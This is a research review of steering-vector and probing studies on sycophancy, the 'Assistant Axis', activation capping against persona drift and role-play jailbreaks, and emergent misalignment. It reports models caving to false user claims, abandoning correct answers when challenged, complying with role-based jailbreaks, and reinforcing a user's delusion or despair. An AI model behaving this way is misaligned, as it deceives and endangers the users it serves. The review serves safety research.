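A harder test, on questions about common misconceptions, left room for both behaviours to change. Qwen3-30B agreed with a user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with a correct claim in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 points. Vennemeyer and colleagues report a selectivity of 25.7, which pools this result with that of adding the vector. But genuine agreement started much lower, so it had less room to fall. Relative to its starting rate, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, a ratio of about three. Even that ratio is very uncertain, because 0.2 points of 2,451 questions is only about five answers. Subtracting the vector seems to have preserved correct agreement, but it also left most of the sycophancy.

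### An agreement signal and a truth signal

Two directions can be perpendicular even if a model has only one mechanism for agreeing. Suppose it has one internal signal for whether its response agrees with the user and another for whether the response is true, each equal to 1 or −1.

| Response | Agrees | True |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 1 | −1 |
| Genuine agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Correct disagreement | −1 | 1 |
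| Incorrect disagreement | −1 | −1 |

With equal numbers of each response, subtracting the average of the other three rows from the first gives a sycophancy direction of (4/3, −4/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (4/3, 4/3). These directions are perpendicular, even though the model has only one signal for agreement. In early layers, before the model represents what is true, only the agreement signal would differ between rows, so the two directions would coincide. Vennemeyer and colleagues found this pattern. They could also still detect sycophantic agreement after removing the genuine-agreement directions, but that would be true in this example too.

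Subtracting this sycophancy direction makes the model agree less and favor true answers more. Both changes push the model away from the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they roughly cancel when the user is right. The vector could therefore be useful and fairly selective even if the model has no special mechanism for deference. How well it preserved correct agreement would depend on how clearly the model represented the truth. It would offer little protection on questions the model was unsure about, and none on matters of taste, such as whether tea is better than coffee.

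Such a vector would still be a content intervention. Pushing the model towards truth could make it answer "Canberra" even when asked what the user thinks. Neither study tested for this.

### Reconciling the two results

The two studies differ in nearly everything that could affect specificity.

| | Buchan | Vennemeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models steered | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a brief trial on Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B |
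| What counts as sycophantic | Agreeing with both sides, mostly on matters of taste | Repeating a false claim |
| Contrast behind the vector | Disagreement against all agreement | One kind of agreement against every other response |
| Where the activations come from | Just before the answer, mainly at layer 8 | The end of the response, at every layer |
| Main steering test | Reducing agreement | Adding sycophantic agreement and removing genuine agreement |

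The contrast used to build the vector probably matters most. A vector built from all agreement will affect all agreement, while one built to distinguish false agreement from true may spare the true kind. Depth could also matter, since layer 8 is a quarter of the way through Llama-3-8B, and the two kinds of agreement had barely begun to separate at a similar depth in Qwen3-30B. But depth can't fully explain the difference in results, because Buchan's vector was also unspecific at layer 16. Some of the difference may come from the models, since Llama-3-8B is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest selectivity for sycophantic agreement of the three models.

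It also matters when the activations are read, because once a response contains "18 − 12 = 5", they can reflect an error already written. Predicting that a model is about to give in is much harder. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tried to predict this in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. After a correct answer, a user objected in one of four ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or saying the answer was upsetting. The models switched to a wrong answer 42% and 43% of the time.

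Aamir and Bin Adil built a difference-of-means direction from pairs of conversations about the same question, one in which the model gave in and one in which it didn't. In a pilot with 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to build it but only 0.53 on questions left out, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With more data, the best scores on left-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The same method scored perfectly at detecting whether the user had objected at all, so it could find a direction when one existed.

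In Buchan's study, activations also taken before the answer predicted agreement on new topics with a score of 0.81. His task was easier, because a model can learn to reject "the Earth is flat" and accept "the Earth is round" without representing deference. Comparing conversations about the same question removes that advantage. Aamir and Bin Adil tested only very small models and did not try steering because they found no usable direction. Their null result is a good reason to distrust directions tested only on the examples that produced them, but larger models may still have a sycophancy direction.

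A decisive comparison would build both kinds of vector in the same model, at several layers, and use them on questions where the model gives in to false claims about half the time. It would then measure agreement with true claims that the model barely accepts. An alternative is to build vectors from roles, such as a skeptic, instead of from agreement. Kelkar and colleagues found that these rivalled a targeted sycophancy vector.

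### Attention heads that respond to doubt

Steering a few attention heads may be more specific than steering the whole residual stream. Buchan suggests that some heads might distinguish deference from factual agreement, and that this distinction might be lost when their output is added to the stream. If so, steering those heads should reduce deference without reducing correct agreement. If the difference arises only later, as the model writes its answer, steering heads at a single layer should be no more specific than his vector.

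In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions and followed every answer with the same objection, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They then trained linear probes to distinguish replies that abandoned a correct answer from replies that kept it.

In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. This doesn't necessarily contradict the failure of Aamir and Bin Adil, because the examples here included the model's second reply, and a probe could do well by detecting "My apologies". The accurate probes on individual attention heads were mostly on a small group of heads in the middle layers. Steering along those probes' directions worked better than steering the residual stream or the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process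 each token separately).

The table shows the effect of steering the heads. The last column is not in the paper but follows from the other figures. If a₁ and a₂ are the shares of first and second answers that are correct, and s is the share of correct answers abandoned, then the share of wrong answers corrected is

c = (a₂ − a₁(1 − s)) / (1 − a₁)

| Model | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
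|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, unsteered | 52.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-4B, heads steered | 54.8% | 53.6% | 34.4% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered | 51.8% | 37.2% | 51.7% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, heads steered | 51.2% | 49.3% | 25.0% | 22% |

With steering, Gemma corrected more wrong answers and Llama only slightly fewer. If steering had simply made the models stubborn, both would have corrected far fewer. This is the best sign in any of these studies that the effect is specific to sycophancy, but it doesn't test whether the models still agree with correct claims, because the user never proposed an answer and the models had to find the correction themselves. Whether steering also makes models ignore good evidence is a separate question.

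The size of the benefit is less certain. Steering the heads with random vectors reduced Llama's rate of abandoning correct answers from 51.7% to 42.7%, about a third of the full effect, and an instruction to stay truthful reduced it to 37.5%. Neither helped in Gemma. When Genadi and colleagues steered the heads on two other question sets, the rate fell by 1 to 8 points in all four comparisons, but in Llama the instruction reduced it slightly more on one set.

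The researchers also compared the sycophancy directions with the "truthful" directions of Li and colleagues. About a third of the 32 most informative heads were the same for both, and the directions within heads were weakly opposed, with an average cosine of −0.22. If the model simply had one agreement signal and one truth signal, the cosine would be about −0.71. Steering Gemma towards truth made its answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it abandoned a correct answer. So resisting an objection seems to involve more than a stronger truth signal.

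These heads seem closer to a signal that the user has objected than to a frame signal. The most informative ones attend mostly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology. Like the router in the cup stories, they seem to affect the answer without supplying one, but the router selected between two stated values. Here, as in Chen and colleagues' test of the same objection, the user has offered no value to select. Steering these heads may change how much weight the model gives to the objection.

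Genadi and colleagues could have tested whether the steered model could still report the user's view by asking it, "Did I think your first answer was right?" A "no" would mean that the model still had access to the user's view but was less influenced by it. A "yes" would mean that the intervention had made the user's objection inaccessible to the model. The attention patterns alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the researchers treat them as correlations.

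### Two methods from the summer of 2026

Newer methods try to find a better direction by choosing their training examples or tokens more carefully. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) take a neutral reply from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and have the model rewrite it three times to be increasingly sycophantic and three times to be increasingly dismissive. They then use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that become steadily more active towards one end of this scale. To reduce sycophancy, they switch off the features that become more active with sycophancy or steer against them.

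The score measures how often the steered model's replies validated the user, avoided being direct or accepted the user's framing, so lower is better. The best of ten steered versions scored 0.33, the same as the better of two prompts, while persona vectors scored 0.43. The other steered versions scored as high as 0.48, and the test used only 50 scenarios. The comparison doesn't include the unsteered model, so it can't show how much any method helped.

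The features also seem to capture flattery more than deference. Their total activity correlated at 0.75 with overt flattery, but only at 0.03 with conforming to the user's beliefs and at about the same level with failing to correct a false assumption. This is not surprising, since the most sycophantic rewrites address the user in terms such as "Supreme Being". If praise and agreement have separate directions, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found, switching off these features might make a model gush less but leave it just as likely to say "Sydney". Bohacek and colleagues report no test of agreement with users who are right.

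*Beacon* (2025) reports a related pattern in Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary difference-of-means vector. Steering raised accuracy on a sycophancy test from 67% to 76%, mostly by removing failures caused by emotional wording. Agreement hidden behind hedged language rose from 27% to 64% of failures. The test had only 45 items, so this is a rise from about four cases to seven, but it suggests that a drop in total failures can hide a shift towards subtler agreement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues more generally that a single score doesn't show why a model agrees, and that different causes may need different remedies.

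The second method, from *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026), is to look for the words that lead a model to defer. The researchers gave five 8B models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from one or two fictional experts, and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's choice. In four of the five models, the expert's claim had more influence relative to the expert's credentials when the model deferred than when it resisted. To build a steering vector, the researchers blanked out the five most influential tokens in each sycophantic example and averaged the resulting changes in activations.

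Steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout. The largest drop was in Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct, from 96.1% to 25.1%, and the lowest results for four of the five models were between 24% and 26%. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as the models reaching a similar state with much less deference.

But the questions had four options, so a model that ignored the question and guessed would also match the expert's wrong answer 25% of the time. A model that always chose the same letter would match it about as often, because each question appeared once with each of its three wrong answers. Three steered results, from two models, are exactly 24.3%, which could happen if the models had started repeating one letter. The published formula is also puzzling because it adds the vector that represents the influence of the persuasive tokens, which should increase deference unless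 the sign is a misprint.

The paper gives no accuracy figures after steering, and the researchers chose the layer and strength for each model solely to minimize the sycophancy rate. Every expert in the test was wrong, so the results can't show whether the models would still have agreed with one who was right. The method would be a success if a steered model answered most questions correctly whether the expert was right or wrong. If it was correct only about a quarter of the time in both cases, steering would have destroyed its ability to answer.

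## Steering the role a model plays

Most of the sycophancy vectors described so far came from examples of a model agreeing or giving in. Another approach is to change the character the model plays. A skeptic should flatter less than a salesman, and a model that keeps to its usual role may avoid the flattery that comes with drifting from it. Lu and colleagues built the main tools for this, including vectors for hundreds of characters and a way to keep a model close to its default one. Kelkar and colleagues then used some of these character vectors against sycophancy.

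### Vectors for 275 characters

Lu and colleagues studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, some of them ordinary occupations, such as lawyer, and others stranger, such as ghost or hive. They extracted the vectors as follows.

1. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work.
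2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model had fully played the role, had partly played it while still calling itself an AI, or had not played it at all.
4. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the responses that passed, usually at the middle layer. Full and partial performances got separate vectors, so one role could have two.
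5. The models also answered the same questions as themselves, to provide a vector for the default Assistant.

The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the role vectors, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. The first component had nearly the same meaning in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' alignment with this component correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less consistent. The second ran roughly from collective beings to individuals in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma.

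With each component scaled so that the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine. So the main difference between characters, as these models represent them, is how much they resemble the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a difference of means:

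axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

At the middle layer of each model, this direction has a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component. The researchers recommend using the difference of means for new models, because the first component may represent something else in them. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the first component did not clearly separate the assistant-like roles from the rest.

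The axis is a difference of means, so it contains every difference between its two sets. A response counted as fully playing a role only if the model didn't mention being an AI, and ghosts and bards speak more theatrically than assistants do. The axis must therefore include some difference in writing style and in how often the model mentions being an AI, along with any difference in the role the model is playing.

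A role vector also depends on which part of the text its activations come from. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) describes another direction for roles, which runs from individuals to institutions. In a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the version computed from the role prompt had a cosine of only 0.16 with the version computed from the responses, though it still ordered the roles well. A role vector built from responses may therefore capture a character's writing style better than the model's representation of being that character.

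Models seem to have something like the axis before anyone trains them to be assistants. When Lu and colleagues ran the same responses through the base version of Gemma, the first component had a cosine of 0.93 with the original. Both versions read identical text, so this shows only that the base model already distinguishes the characters. Steering gives somewhat stronger evidence. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious purposes less often.

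### Pushing a model out of its role

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers assigned models one of 50 assistant-like roles and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen gave its name as Qwen even when prompted to be a debugger. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones equally often. Stronger steering often made the models' answers mystical and poetic, which is further evidence that the axis includes style.

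Steering the models towards the Assistant significantly reduced their harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks tested assigned the model a character who would willingly help with something harmful. Without steering, the three models gave harmful responses to 1,100 of these prompts between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when the same requests came without the character. Steering raised refusals only slightly, because the steered models usually still discussed the question but gave a harmless answer.

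### Conversations that cause drift

In the drift experiments, Lu and colleagues had another language model (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2) play the user, with instructions to be a particular person with a particular problem. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. They then projected the activations from each reply onto the axis to measure how assistant-like the tested model was at that point.

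Coding conversations stayed in the Assistant's normal range. Writing conversations mostly did too, though Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models away from the Assistant end, whichever model played the user. In Llama, philosophy had the largest effect.

The models seem to respond mostly to the latest message, although the word "drift" suggests that small changes build up over time. The content of the user's last message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model may therefore drift largely because the user's messages become more personal or more philosophical. Messages can also bring a model back. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen playing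 a broker of inside information, and ordinary how-to questions returned it to the Assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the trials.

*Many Are My Names* gives some evidence that some models shift out of the default Assistant role faster than others. It identifies features that distinguish detached Assistant replies from immersed role-play and storytelling. When a user expressed strong emotion to the default Assistant, these features sometimes became active and the replies turned theatrical. Gemma-3-4B shifted immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B shifted over several turns.

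A low position on the axis is not necessarily a problem, since a reply about grief should differ from one about code. To see whether position predicts harm, Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. The axis measures how far a model is from its usual role, but it is little help in identifying which role has replaced it. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses.

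### Activation capping

Pushing a model towards the Assistant all the time would also change replies that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual stream, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same.

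Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) adapts it to stop models from exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. The paper calls a lower limit a "floor" and an upper limit a "cap". Its experiments show the expected tradeoff, with stronger thresholds altering more of the model's activations.

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected the projections of 912,000 default and role-playing responses and tried four percentiles as thresholds. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They applied the formula at every token, and the best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma.

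With these settings, harmful responses to the role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Performance held up on four capability tests, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic's own summary of the paper puts the reduction in harmful responses at roughly 50%.)

The 60% reduction is relative. If a model gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the jailbreaks before capping, it would still do so for about 26% to 35% afterwards. The figure may also slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the same kinds of test to choose the layers and threshold.

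They also replayed several conversations in which a model had drifted into harmful behaviour. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged its claims about consciousness and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama was acting as a distressed user's companion and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

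These examples are encouraging, especially because the first involves a kind of sycophancy. But each replay reused the user's messages, which were written in response to the uncapped model. A user who got more cautious replies might have calmed down, or pushed harder and caused the capped model to fail.

The capability tests also don't measure creative writing or harmless role-play, the behaviour that capping is most likely to harm. Requests for a particular authorial voice lower the projection, so capping would act on them. In the inside-information example, the capped Qwen still took on the role and rightly redirected the harmful requests, but one example can't show that a capped model plays harmless roles convincingly. Lu and colleagues also report that the threshold is close to the average projection of a normal Assistant response. Capping may therefore alter many tokens in ordinary replies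 too, even if the test scores don't show it.

### The axis in other languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) is the best replication so far and also a serious criticism of the threshold. Yoo, Rozen and Harris rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as close as two runs of the paper's own procedure were to each other. The axis evidently doesn't depend much on the exact list of roles.

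The axis varies by language. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and averaged 0.743. Noise explains only part of the difference, because the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception. It has plenty of web text, but its cosine with English was only 0.62, the lowest of the study's 11 high-resource languages (those other than English with more than 1% of web pages).

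Yoo and colleagues then compared Qwen's default state in each language with the English threshold for capping, and found that only English was above it. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter the model's average activations in all 30 other languages, even when the model was behaving normally, with the largest changes in the languages with the least text. They did not test capping, so they can't say whether this would make the replies worse.

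They suggest that in low-resource languages the model starts closer to role-playing and needs less of a push to adopt a harmful character. Another of their results makes this explanation less certain. Qwen fully played its assigned role in 82% of responses in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones, which is odd if it starts closer to role-playing in the latter. Its activations may differ between languages in ways that affect the projection without making it less of an assistant. Poor translations or errors by the judge could also have lowered the 38% figure.

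Ordinary steering transferred across languages better than the threshold did. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests with a role-based jailbreak in nine languages. Pushing Qwen towards the Assistant lowered the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Each language's own axis worked only slightly better than the English one. For example, pushing away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced a harmful rate 2.1 points higher than pushing along the English axis. An operator could therefore use the English axis in other languages, but would need to set a separate threshold for each.

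### Long coding sessions

Coding was the safest kind of conversation in the original drift experiments. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextEcho* with 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, some thousands of steps long. At various points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy. An answer like "I don't have preferences" scored 3, and enthusiastically choosing Python scored 0. They compared each score with the score after filler text of the same length.

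Lu and colleagues had found Qwen 3 32B and other models stable in coding conversations, but Qwen scored 0.47 points lower after real sessions than after filler, and the drop appeared in all 57 sessions. The gap varied widely among newer models. In September 2026, it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model answered questions about code. Ding and colleagues changed the subject and judged how personal the answer was. The model was also usually reading another model's transcript, so it may have been imitating that model's manner. Unrelated real sessions had about the same effect, and the gap was present near the start and did not grow. This looks more like an immediate response to a certain kind of context than a gradual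 loss of role.

The change is also fairly mild. Models still identified themselves as AIs, and a stated preference for Python is little evidence of danger. The size of the change depends on the judge. For the main model in the full set of sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, so they disagreed about whether there was any drift.

Ding and colleagues added the Assistant Axis to Qwen's activations after a coding session. As they increased the strength, the projection returned towards its normal value, but the judged score fell by 0.24 instead of recovering. Someone monitoring only the projection would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. The experiment is weak evidence against capping, because it tested only a few strengths and added a fixed amount at one layer instead of capping several layers. It is better evidence that a model's projection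 on the axis can match the Assistant's when its responses don't sound like the Assistant.

### Borrowing a skeptic

Keeping a model in its default role can't help if that role is sycophantic, as it is when the model says "Sydney" in its first reply. Kelkar and colleagues instead tried moving the model into a more critical role. They took the published vectors for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, none of which had been built with sycophancy in mind. They subtracted the default Assistant vector from each and added the result at the middle layer of Gemma 2 27B or Qwen 3 32B.

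They compared the roles with a purpose-built vector, made using Panickssery and colleagues' method from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test had 300 philosophy questions. In each, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. They asked each question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time.

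The main measure is the sycophancy logit:

sycophancy logit = log p(answer matching the user) − log p(other answer)

At a logit of 0, the model has no preference between the two answers. Qwen's average before steering was 3.00, which corresponds to the user's answer being about 20 times as likely as the other. Gemma's was 1.01, or nearly three times as likely. The table shows how each vector changed the logit and the share of answers that matched the user's opinion.

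| Vector | Gemma: logit | Gemma: matching answers | Qwen: logit | Qwen: matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

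On average, the vectors for the three roles reduced the logit 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen, even though somebody else had made the role vectors for another purpose.

The 98% figure depends on the measure used. By the number of answers that changed, the role vectors had only 62% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Qwen. The Judge vector accounts for much of the gap, since it lowered the logit by 1.70 but the share of matching answers by only 4.4 points. A vector that made Qwen less sure of everything could produce the same pattern by shrinking its preference for the user's answer without often reversing it. Even with the Skeptic vector, Qwen sided with the user about two thirds of the time.

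On Gemma, the logit is a more reliable measure than the share of matching answers. The roles lowered that share from 59.7% to about 50%, but a model that always picked option A would also score 50%, and Gemma was already close to doing that. Averaging the logit over both orders of the options largely cancels this preference for A.

### How much of the effect belongs to the role

The biggest problem for the Qwen result is that random vectors also lowered the logit. At the same strength as the roles, they lowered it by 0.76 on average, about 40% of the roles' effect. Their effects also varied so much that the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The purpose-built vector did no better by this measure. On Gemma, the roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average, so the Gemma result is much better evidence that the choice of role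 matters.

Kelkar and colleagues also steered models towards three agreeable roles, Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator. On Gemma, this increased sycophancy by an average of only 0.03. Qwen was a poor test because it already agreed with users 84% of the time, and strong steering towards Pacifist made it repeat itself. These results don't refute the finding that critical roles reduce sycophancy, since a peacekeeper may try to reconcile two views without adopting the user's. But they do mean that a role's name doesn't reliably indicate how steering with its vector will change a model's answers.

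Two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy on Gemma when the researchers steered towards them, but on Qwen when they steered away. The direction could differ between models because the researchers tried each vector in both directions and at several strengths, then chose the setting that worked best on a separate set of sycophancy questions. Although the vectors were ready-made, choosing the settings required data, and anyone using a new role vector would need similar data even to know which direction to steer in.

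Kelkar and colleagues left these two roles out of their averages. Including them would lower Gemma's average from 68% to 59%. The same average for Qwen would not be meaningful, because it would combine steering towards some roles with steering away from others.

The role vectors are nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, with absolute cosines below 0.17. This does not establish that they reduce sycophancy by a different route, and Kelkar and colleagues do not claim that it does. Two perpendicular vectors can still affect the same later computation. The purpose-built vector also comes from the last token before a multiple-choice answer, while the role vectors come from whole written responses. In *The Granularity Axis*, a similar change of position reduced the cosine between two versions of the same contrast to 0.16. The low cosines here may reflect where the researchers measured as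 much as what the vectors represent.

The purpose-built vector points towards sycophancy, and on Gemma the vectors for the critical roles had zero or slightly positive cosines with it. Steering towards those roles therefore didn't push Gemma against that direction, so the reduction in sycophancy must have come from other components of the role vectors.

### A new perspective or more disagreement?

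A model playing a skeptic might be less sycophantic because it answers from an independent point of view, or just because it objects to whatever the user says. We can't tell which from the philosophy questions, because they have no agreed answers and any move away from the user's view counts as an improvement.

Kelkar and colleagues tested for excessive disagreement using 16 factual claims, eight true and eight false. Qwen gave the correct fact every time without steering, with the purpose-built vector, and when steered with Skeptic or Judge. With Devil's Advocate, 13 responses were clearly correct and three were inconclusive. These results are reassuring about basic knowledge, but the claims were easy, such as that 2 + 2 = 4. The grader was an AI that knew which vector was in use, and many of the saved responses were cut short.

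More importantly, the reviewer checked whether the correct fact appeared, not whether the model agreed with the user. The reviewer would have marked a response correct even if it objected to a true claim and then restated that claim as a correction. The probes therefore can't replace Buchan's dual-stance test. In one published example, Gemma steered with the Skeptic vector told a user defending John Locke's philosophy "I must respectfully disagree", but its multiple-choice answer to the same question did not change. In that case, the vector seems to have changed how Gemma replied more than its underlying judgement.

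Disagreement is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, Contrarian should have been the best role, but on Gemma it had the smallest effect of the five critical roles, at −0.29. On Qwen, steering away from Contrarian reduced sycophancy by 2.27, more than steering towards Skeptic did. Steering towards the default Assistant also lowered the logit, by 0.38 on Gemma and by 2.41 on Qwen, the largest reduction of any vector on Qwen. That is hard to explain by disagreement, but Qwen is so sensitive to random vectors that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from its results.

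None of this shows that a role vector changes the frame, since a skeptic and an assistant can each report either what the user believes or what is true. Adding the Skeptic vector during the cup stories would test whether it does, and the same test would work for a sycophancy vector.

The philosophy questions could also be more informative if the test included a version of each without a user opinion. Suppose a model slightly favours free will when asked neutrally. If the Skeptic vector made it answer independently, it should give roughly that answer whether or not the user believed in free will. If the vector added disagreement, the model would shift from its neutral answer away from the user's view in both cases, so it would reject free will when the user believed in it.

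## What role-play changes inside the model

A model playing Charles Darwin will answer that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists no longer believe exists. If the role only changes whose view the model gives, the model should still represent this claim as false while playing Darwin, and ending the role should bring back the modern answer. If the role also changes what the model represents as true, ending it may not bring back the modern answer.

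In June 2026, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black published *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which used truth probes to test the question in its title. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the probes' readings, while some deeper kinds of training changed them more. Other researchers found that a long conversation can reverse such readings without any training.

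### Fifteen characters from the past

The researchers chose ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, a language model wrote 120 claims that the character would have believed, like the one about the aether, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All of these claims are false today, so a difference between the two sets should come from the character and not from whether the claims are true.

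They gave these characters to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways:

1. A system prompt described the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
2. Up to 32 first-person questions and answers gave biographical facts without naming the character.
3. Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
4. Open Character Training, a longer procedure, taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

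The fifth method used emergent misalignment instead of a historical figure. Emergent misalignment is an effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Training Llama on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated open-ended questions from 0% to 6%.

Llama identified itself as the character in 100% of answers with the system prompt, 98.4% after fine-tuning, and only 50.4% with 32 biographical facts.

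To compare models, the researchers rescaled each truth probe's score s:

calibrated score = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

Here m_F and m_T are the average scores of simple false and true statements, so a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. A rise of 0.05 is a twentieth of the way from false to true.

The researchers also ran two tests of behaviour. In one, they wrote the false claim into the model's own turn and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives Llama's behaviour and the calibrated changes for both models.

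| Training | Llama: change in truth score | Qwen: change in truth score | Llama defends the claim | Llama reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | +0.089 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on in-character answers mostly changed how the model talked. Afterwards, Llama's average score was 0.43 for the character's false beliefs and 0.86 for claims that were true both then and now. Training raised the score for the false beliefs by only 0.05, so it must have started near 0.38, perhaps because old scientific errors sound more plausible than the false statements that define zero on the scale. When challenged on a claim, the model often withdrew it while staying in character.

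The other two rows are harder to compare because they measure different things. The figures for character training are the rise in scores for the character's false beliefs minus the rise for false claims the character would have rejected. The figures for emergent misalignment cover statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. Scores for ordinary false facts rose by only 0.01 in Llama, so the model did not come to represent falsehoods in general as true. Some of the statements whose scores rose, such as praise for Hitler, are moral judgements as much as factual claims.

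A fairer comparison used two Llama models trained on the same number of examples, one on in-character answers from Ada Lovelace and the other to produce emergent misalignment. With 7,049 examples, the truth score rose by 0.17 for Lovelace's false beliefs in the first model and by 0.44 for the atrocity claims in the second. The models defended these claims 3.3% and 45.8% of the time, respectively. This suggests that emergent misalignment goes deeper than ordinary role-play, but the effect sizes are rough. The main analysis found a rise of 0.28, rather than 0.44, for the same amount of misalignment training, and in Qwen the two kinds of training barely differed with 4,000 examples.

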